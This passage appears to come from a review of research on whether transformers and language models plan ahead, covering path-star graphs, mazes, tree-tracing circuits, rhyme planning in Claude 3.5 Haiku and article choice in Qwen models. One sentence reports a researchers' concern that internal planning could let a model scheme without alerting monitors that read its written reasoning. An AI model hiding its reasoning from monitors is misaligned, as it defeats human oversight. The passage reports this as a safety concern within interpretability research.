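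Once the network has learned this shortcut, only the first step still rewards it for tracing an arm. To get that step right, the network has to perform several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any one of them usually leads to the wrong answer. Suppose the network could carry out each lookup in $c$ different ways, of which one is correct. For an arm that needs $l$ lookups, there are

$$c^{\,l}$$

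combinations. With ten ways and five lookups, this makes 100,000 combinations, and getting four of the five lookups right would reduce the loss no more than getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training then has no gradual route to the solution. The argument depends on the network having to learn each lookup separately. If training happened to favour using the same lookup every time, there would be only ten possibilities to try.

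### Success on every step but one

The experiments fitted this explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model on up to 200,000 graphs. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, but with new numbers and a new order of arrows. The models reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they found the right path only about once in $d$ attempts, the same rate as guessing (50 percent with two arms and 20 percent with five).

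To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first step. In almost all settings, the models followed that arm to its end nearly every time, even if the goal was on another arm. So the models could continue a path almost perfectly but could not work out which one to start.

The most successful repair was to train the models to output the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Even the small models trained from scratch could then solve the task, because each step backwards requires only a single lookup and no look-ahead. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a related approach for trees, in which a one-layer transformer writes the path from the goal to the root before writing the forward path.

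In another fix, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the path in forward order but hid the correct earlier steps behind identical blank tokens, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Most of the models could not fit even the training data, but some learned to solve the easier graphs. These models became accurate on the last steps first and the earlier ones later, as expected if they learned to trace the path back from the goal. A model that succeeds this way must compute the whole path before it outputs the first step. The same architecture can therefore look ahead on this task, even though ordinary next-token training did not teach it to.

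Later papers agree that the difficulty comes from training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes it to optimisation with the next-token objective, since a transformer can represent the solution. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) calls it an open question whether an ordinary language model can learn the task under teacher forcing.

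Training with blank tokens does not reliably solve the task, as *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes. A newer method, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. It solved close to 100 percent of path-star graphs of every shape tested.

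### Why mazes are easier to learn

The maze models also learned by ordinary next-token prediction, yet Stan and Terry clearly did not guess their first steps. The difference is probably due to where the forks are. A path-star graph has one fork, always at the same distance from the goal, while the path through a branching maze may pass several, some of them close to the goal. At a fork right beside the goal, the network only has to identify which opening is the goal, and at a fork one step earlier it needs one lookup. It can learn these short cases first and then extend the method to longer ones.

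The shortcut also fails at these forks, because the previous cell does not determine the next one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested the effect by comparing two-armed stars with binary trees in which every step of the path required a choice. With next-token training, the model stayed at 50 percent accuracy on the stars but began to learn on the trees. Training it to predict several tokens at once still worked better.

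This may also explain why Ivanitskiy's smaller model was so bad at choosing the first step. Its corridors resemble stars with two arms, and after the first step the model could just keep going. Goals in corridors can be close to the start, unlike those in path-star graphs, so the model may have learned to solve only the short cases.

### Tracing the path back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found such a backward method inside a transformer they trained on 150,000 randomly generated binary trees, each with 16 nodes. The network received a tree's connections in random order, its root and a goal at the end of one branch, and learned to predict the path from the root to the goal. The training data contained only correct paths, with no record of a search. The network had six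 layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

In the first layer, the attention head copies the upper node of each connection to the position of the lower one, much as the first-layer heads of Stan and Terry collect both ends of a connection. It also copies the goal to the position from which the network will predict the next step. Each later layer looks up the node just copied, finds the node above it and copies that one too. In the 3×3 maze, with the start as the root, this method would recover the route in the following order.

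| Layer | Cell copied to the current position |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,2), the goal |
| 2 | (1,2) |
| 3 | (2,2) |
| 4 | (2,1) |
| 5 | (2,0), the right first step |

Each node in the trees has only one node above it, but maze connections have no direction, so a real maze network would also need a way to avoid turning back.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only carries the node two steps above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers swapped the outputs between such trees and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

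$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ its loss after the swap, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the loss from assigning every token the same probability. A value of 1 means the swap did not raise the loss. For paths of up to five steps, the value was close to 1.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a transformer trained only to predict recorded steps can look ahead. Before outputting the first step, the network computes specific later nodes of the path and uses them to choose that step. The evidence is more precise than the corresponding result for Leela, because the swaps identify which future node each head carries. But the network isn't searching, because each node leads back to only one other, so there are no alternatives to compare.

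### When the goal is too far away

With six layers, the network can climb at most five steps, but some of the trees contained longer paths. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it handles these by tracing several parts of the tree in parallel, using tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. One position might hold the last few nodes before the goal, while another holds the piece of the path above them. If the two pieces overlap, the network can join them at the current position and climb several steps at once.

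A linear probe decoded these stored pieces with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing them with pieces from another tree did not affect predictions on paths of up to four steps and hardly changed those on paths of five. On longer paths, the replacement clearly disrupted the predictions, so the network does use the pieces when a path requires them.

The last two layers also apply a rougher rule. They raise the probability of nodes directly below the current one but lower it for nodes at the end of a branch. This improves the guess when the goal is still far away, because a branch that ends immediately cannot be right. The rule involves only one step of lookahead and does not use the goal's location.

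It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other networks. The detailed analysis covered only inputs that listed the connections from the bottom of the tree up, although the training data listed them in random order. The network also had different tokens for a node depending on which end of a connection it was at, which makes the lookups easier.

### Larger graphs

A network can look further ahead in the same number of layers if it stores sets of nodes instead of a single path. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found a method of this kind in small transformers trained on paths through directed graphs. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. If A's set contains B, and B's set contains C, merging the two sets adds C to A's set. If each set covers everything within two steps, one merge extends it to four steps, and the next to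 eight.

The network can then choose the neighbour whose set contains the goal. This is closer to search than backward chaining is, because the network has information about which nodes can be reached through several neighbours. But the sets don't include the routes to those nodes, so the network could choose the right first step without having worked out the second.

The models learned this method only when trained on the right distribution of graphs. One likely reason is that in many random graphs the goal is close or easy to find with simple rules, so training on them rarely requires looking far ahead. Larger graphs remained difficult regardless of model size. In the main experiments the network had to find the next step without writing out intermediate steps, but letting it write them out did not solve the problem with larger graphs either.

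That result is easier to interpret with a theory of what transformers can represent. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it finds the goal or runs out of new nodes, then goes back and tries another. They proved that for any number of layers $k \geq 3$, some transformer can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a fixed distance. Counting the move to the neighbour, this look-ahead horizon is

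$$L = 1 + 2^{\,k-3}.$$

It grows exponentially because each additional layer doubles the distance that the stored sets cover.

| Layers | Look-ahead horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 513 |

A five-layer network of this kind would be just deep enough to choose correctly at the start of the 3×3 maze, if its input listed each connection in both directions. If the goal is out of range, the network uses ordinary depth-first search. The check detects only whether the goal is within range, so the network may not choose the shortest route.

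These horizons are for networks whose weights Ma and Sojoudi chose themselves. Their construction also lets every token attend to later ones, which transformers trained on game records cannot do. The construction shows that a fairly shallow network can compute a long look-ahead, so a lack of layers alone need not explain why trained models struggle. But it does not show that training would find the right weights.

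Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning is much narrower. It covers a two-layer network in which they fixed the first layer in advance and trained only part of the second. They trained it on written search traces, including the steps back out of dead ends, from many relabelled copies of one small graph. Under these conditions, the network learns to carry out depth-first search on new graphs of the same size. In a test with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid next step in all 64,325 search states they tried.

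A valid step in depth-first search may lead into a dead end, though. In the 3×3 maze, the trained network could go up first and write

(1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (0,1) (0,0) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1) (2,2) (1,2) (0,2)

This takes 11 moves instead of five, but every move follows the rules of the search. The network finds the goal by writing out its exploration, and its first step requires no look-ahead.

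## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Most of the transformers described so far learned a single game or puzzle, while a language model learns from many kinds of text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* offers one way to compare the two by applying the same method to transformers trained on an artificial grammar, on path-finding and on ordinary web text.

### One measure for grammar, paths and text

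The method starts with everything the model computes from its input before it outputs anything. The researchers trained a network to compress these activations, apart from those of the last layer, into one of 256 codes. They trained another to compress the final activation behind each later token into one of 64 codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information,

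$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

The mutual information between the two codes is zero if they are unrelated. It is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, if the later token has two equally likely codes and the input code always determines which one occurs. A high value for a token ten places ahead means that the model's activations before it starts writing carry information about how it will choose that token.

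For short paths, the compression reduces about 590,000 numbers to a single code. The researchers warn that they use mutual information only for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. They divide each value by the largest one in the same experiment, so the results show how quickly the information falls off within a task, but not which task has more of it.

In the grammar, the value was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that ten tokens later. It did not decline steadily in the path-finding models. On paths with two nodes between start and goal, the activations were more informative about the second node than the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann's tree transformer did. On paths with four nodes in between, the value stayed comparatively high throughout.

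Part of this difference may come from the tasks. A sentence in the grammar can continue in many correct ways, whereas the list of connections determines which routes reach the goal. Any good summary of that list could therefore share information with the later steps, even if the model had not yet worked out the route.

In the experiment on ordinary text, the researchers used an eight-layer model trained on web pages and looked for the earlier activations that were most informative about the next token. These were mostly in the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens, especially at the final token. The experiment locates the information behind the next prediction but does not measure how far ahead the model computes.

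### Traces of the path not taken

Each path-finding graph had two correct routes and at least one decoy that led elsewhere. For graphs the model solved, the researchers compared how informative its early activations were about the correct route it did not take with how informative they were about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations were more informative about the unused correct route. The table also includes results for models trained to predict two tokens at once.

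| Training | Short paths: accuracy | Short paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92% | 7.60 | 60% | 1.45 |
| Two tokens at once | 88% | 6.29 | 85% | 1.82 |

The models therefore retain some information about correct routes they do not take. This does not show that they search, because a model could mark both routes as leading to the goal without comparing them. The researchers also did not change this information to see whether the model's choice of route changed.

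The next-token result on long paths should also be compared with random choice. Three long routes leave the start and two of them reach the goal, so a model that picked one at random and followed it perfectly would be right about 67 percent of the time. An accuracy of 60 percent is therefore no evidence that the model identified the right routes before its first move. It may have had the same difficulty as models trained on path-star graphs, which learned to continue a path but not to choose the right one.

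Multi-token training did much better on long paths and slightly worse on short ones. It hardly extended the horizon in the grammar and spread the information only a little more evenly across the steps of the long paths. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known direct evidence of look-ahead in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a 30-million-feature substitute for its MLP layers, traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, and tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

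One prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, which suggests that Haiku did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons. Changing the planned word affected the ending only when they changed it at the line break token.

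The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The next line ended with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a sensible line that no longer rhymes with "light".

This evidence is stronger than the evidence from Leela in one respect. Lindsey and colleagues changed the words leading up to a future word by editing Haiku's representation of that word, whereas Jenner's team could not produce the predicted change in Leela's present move by editing its representation of a future move. Haiku also pre-caches its planned word, computing it at the line break and using it several tokens later. There is less evidence that Haiku searches. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same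 time, much like the two lines of play that Cruz found in Leela, but the experiments do not show that Haiku compares them.

The results do not show how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some features or because Haiku does not always plan. They describe their case studies as existence proofs from a biased sample, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Haiku was also trained further as an assistant, so the result cannot show that next-token prediction alone produced the planning.

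### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

A language model can also look ahead over a much shorter distance. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on the word that follows the article. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested the open-weight Qwen-3 models on three choices of this kind.

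| Choice | What the model has to complete | Later word | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | The sentence about financial records | accountant | an |
| "is" or "are" | A count of the dogs that remain after four out of five have left | 1 | is |
| "el" or "la" (Spanish for "the") | A Spanish sentence that names the sea animal with eight tentacles | pulpo (octopus) | el |

They say a model plans only if it represents a specific later word or idea, and that representation causes it both to produce the word or idea and to write a context that suits it. Reading a later token from the activations is not enough to show planning. Their counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, although the task needs no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise uses probes only to find representations compatible with planning,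 and uses activation patching to establish that the model uses them.

This objection also applies to a result in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026). When Llama and Qwen models generated random samples, their activations predicted the next few samples, but predicted later ones much less accurately. As a model's own output accumulated in its input, the predictions came to account for almost 80 percent of the variation in later tokens for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen. The models may have been following a plan more closely, or their output may simply have become more regular.

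Hanna and Ameisen therefore used interventions. They tested models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time, and the models in between improved with size. On the "is/are" task, smaller models could work out the remaining number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They evidently had the later word available but didn't use it when choosing the verb.

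When the researchers switched off the features for "accountant", the probability of "an" fell. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as active raised the probability of "an" considerably, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct. Since "a" is much more common, a model can usually predict it correctly without information about the noun.

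A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding the model's other features fixed. This made the effect on "an" much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through later features, probably those that choose between "a" and "an". The model could also be treating "an accountant" as one long word, though this is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

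This is close to the test that Rofin's Gemma experiment lacked. The result shows look-ahead of a single word. Next-token training directly rewards this, because predicting the noun in advance helps a model predict the article before it.

The same models showed little planning on rhyming couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified the rhyme in advance, but they did not shape the rest of the line to fit it. When Hanna and Ameisen inserted a planned word into ordinary prose, the models sometimes wrote text that led up to it, and larger models did so more often.

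### How often did planning turn up in code?

Few of these studies measured how often a model plans. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features and applied two criteria for planning. First, the feature must promote a particular later token. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. A feature that affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it counts as improvisation.

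Of 60 basic Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma could solve, it planned in 13 by these criteria and improvised in 11. The other 36 had no clear label, often because the later token was already in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

In one problem, the model has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It starts its code with the variable "digits" because it is about to sort them. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for "sort", the model started with a different variable, never sorted the digits, and failed the problem.

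Another example casts some doubt on the criteria. To compute a tetrahedral number, the model writes a formula containing $(n+2)$, and the researchers trace the plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instruction. But "find" seems to come before the words that specify what to find. The model cannot attend to later words, so the feature could not represent a plan for this problem. The criteria may therefore count a general association as planning. They may also miss plans that the autoencoder does not capture, so 13 out of 60 is a rough estimate.

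Gemma also completed the couplet about the carrot, ending its line with "a crunchy habit", but neither the rhyme nor the rest of the line met the criteria for planning. Features for sounds and for compulsion combined only at the last word. Haiku, Qwen and Gemma gave different results on similar tasks, but the models differ in size and training, and researchers studied them with different tools, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one cause.

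The base version of Gemma, which had not been instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It still showed signs of planning, sometimes towards the wrong token. On the tetrahedral number problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan rather than creating planning. If their labels are right, this is evidence that training before instruction tuning can produce look-ahead.

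### Size and rare rewards

The Qwen results suggest that small language models may fail to look ahead where larger ones succeed. But Brinkmann's tree transformer could look five steps ahead with only 1.2 million parameters, about 500 times fewer than the smallest Qwen model. Whether a network learns to look ahead depends on how much doing so helps it predict its training data, as well as on its size.

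In the tree task, every training example required a path to a distant goal. In ordinary text, a model can predict most tokens well without working out a later one, as the small benefit of pre-caching in GPT-2 suggests. A small model may use all its capacity on these more common patterns. A larger one can also learn cases such as "an accountant", where the choice of "an" depends on the next word.

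A language model's training data may still contain many cases where look-ahead helps, even if they are a small share of the text. If it helped with one token in 10,000 (an invented figure), 10 trillion tokens of training data would include a billion such cases, compared with the 150,000 trees in Brinkmann's training set. But these cases would require different things. A couplet requires a rhyme, a Python function may require a sorted list, and a sentence may require a verb that agrees with a later noun. A tree transformer can reuse one lookup at every step, while a language model might learn separate methods for each kind of text.

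This makes it hard to infer from a network trained on one game how often language models look ahead. It also limits what we can infer from failures. For instance, the path-star result may not hold for a model whose training data also contains many easier versions of the task.

### More than one good continuation

The chess experiments used puzzles with one clearly best line, so the researchers knew which future move to look for. Most text has many acceptable continuations. A paragraph about a storm could end with the damage or the next day's weather. Even if a model planned to end with the damage, the plan might not include any particular word, so a probe for one later token could miss it.

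Researchers have dealt with this by choosing unusually constrained text. Rhymes limit the last word of a line, grammar makes the article depend on the word that follows, and tests show whether a program works. These tasks make interventions easier to interpret, but planning is also especially useful in them, so they cannot show how often a model plans when it writes an ordinary email.

A language model's next token is also uncertain, because it is usually sampled. An unlikely token may force the model to abandon its plan, a little like an unexpected reply in chess, although the token comes from the model itself rather than an opponent. A vague plan might survive such changes better than an exact sequence of tokens, but it would be harder to find with the methods used on Leela.

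### When the plan is in the text

A language model can also write out its reasoning before answering, so it can try one possibility, record the result, and then try another. It can search this way without looking ahead inside any one forward pass, just as a maze transformer can by writing out its exploration and backing out of dead ends.

If a model writes out its reasoning first, success on a long planning problem is weak evidence of internal look-ahead, because a model with little internal look-ahead may still plan well in writing. Internal planning also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen worry that it could let a model scheme without alerting monitors that read its written output.

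In a recent chess example, training moves some of this work back inside the network. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, point out that transformers trained on chess data can play well, but that adapting general language models to chess has proved much harder. They connected a language model with 3 billion parameters to a Leela network instead of training it on more games. At first they left both networks unchanged and trained only the connections and some new chess tokens. The training used questions about the board, including its state after up to eight given moves.

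They then had the combined model analyse the positions after its three most promising moves. They merged these analyses into one explanation of the original position and trained the model to produce it without analysing the later positions first. Seven rounds of this raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697. The general language models GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro had estimated ratings of 2071 and 2201 by the same method.

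The procedure resembles Leela's training, in which the network learns to reproduce the results of a search. Bhaskar and colleagues say it improves the model's implicit search and look-ahead, but playing strength cannot confirm this, for the same reasons as in other chess networks. The written explanation does not confirm it either. In one of their examples, the model names its best move before describing the continuation, so the written continuation cannot have helped it choose that move.

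### Reinforcement learning makes later results count

Many current language models act as agents that run code, search the web and respond to what happens. van Duijn and colleagues describe how developers can use reinforcement learning to adapt an agent's behaviour to feedback on its actions. An agent trained this way learns from the results of its actions as well as from existing text, which gives it something in common with self-play networks.

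In a simple form of policy-gradient training, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_h \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\right],$$

where $a_h$ is the action at step $h$, $s_h$ is the history up to that point, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each action, and $R$ is the reward for the whole attempt. If the attempt succeeds, training makes every action in it more probable, including the first. Next-token training, by contrast, makes the recorded token more probable whether or not it led to a good result.

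Training an agent only on success or failure rewards early choices for their later consequences, but the agent can learn good choices without predicting those consequences. It may just learn that running the tests before editing a program usually works. Such an agent also has no search program to imitate, so it is closer to the version of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues trained through games without search.

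In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that policy-gradient training can teach a simplified transformer to search a tree. The model sees only the current node and whether it is an internal node, a dead end or the goal. At each step, it can go down to one of $k$ children or back up. It receives a reward only for reaching the goal, and the attempt ends if it makes an illegal move or repeats a move it has already made from the same node.

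The trained model does depth-first search with two attention heads. One looks up which moves the model has already made from the current node and lowers their probability. The other detects dead ends and makes the model go back up. Once the model has tried every child of a node, the first head has lowered the probability of every move down, so going up becomes the most probable choice.

The proof depends on strong assumptions: every node has either $k$ children or none, all nodes have distinct labels, and the environment reliably identifies dead ends and the goal. Yang and colleagues also fixed most of the attention weights at zero and trained the model first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. Under these conditions, the model also succeeds on deeper trees. The result does not show that a full-sized language model would learn the same method from ordinary tasks.

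The model searches over a series of actions, with the history of moves as its memory, and each forward pass only has to decide what to do next. The model cannot look ahead to an unexplored branch because its input doesn't describe that branch.

The model can still learn which branch to try first. Suppose a node has two children, and the right-hand child is the goal 80 percent of the time. Trying that child first takes one move if it succeeds and three if it fails, or 1.4 moves on average. Trying the left-hand child first takes 2.6 moves on average. Yang and colleagues show that if later rewards count for less, training favours trying the more promising branch first. The model then behaves as if it had thought ahead, although it has only learned which branch usually leads to the goal.

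### How far can game models guide research on language models?

*Internal Planning in Language Models* argues explicitly for using artificial tasks and treats its grammar as a controlled substitute for natural language. Researchers can change the difficulty, generate as much data as they need, and know which answers are right. Lindsey and colleagues discuss their poetry result alongside earlier evidence of planning in games, which suggests that they also see planning in games and in language models as related.

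The language-model results support this view in some respects. The distinction between readable and usable information matters in both settings, and researchers can test it with activation edits. Some failures also look similar. When the base version of Gemma gave the wrong formula despite having features for the right token, the error resembled Leela's tendency to find a winning move and then override it. In both cases, researchers recovered correct answers by changing a competing influence.

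Nainani and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the studies of games support the possibility of learned planning but remain tied to particular tasks and fixed distances. Their own results also give reason for caution, since the same model planned in some Python problems and improvised in others, with no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues went further and attributed Gemma's predictions on ordinary text to breadcrumbs rather than planning, although their test could not rule out look-ahead in the stricter sense.

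These positions are easier to reconcile if researchers use game models to discover mechanisms rather than to estimate how common those mechanisms are. Brinkmann's transformer shows that next-token training can teach a network to trace a path back from a goal. Haiku shows that a language model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. Neither result establishes how often a language model does the same in ordinary use, or whether it uses one general method across different tasks.

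Researchers could test the effect of mixed data more directly by training the same transformer on ordinary text with different amounts of maze data, from a tiny fraction to half of all tokens, and measuring whether it computes the route before its first step. If look-ahead appeared only when mazes were common, that would count against carrying over results from networks trained only on mazes. If it also appeared when mazes were rare, and larger models needed fewer mazes, the small maze transformers would be a much better guide to what large language models learn.
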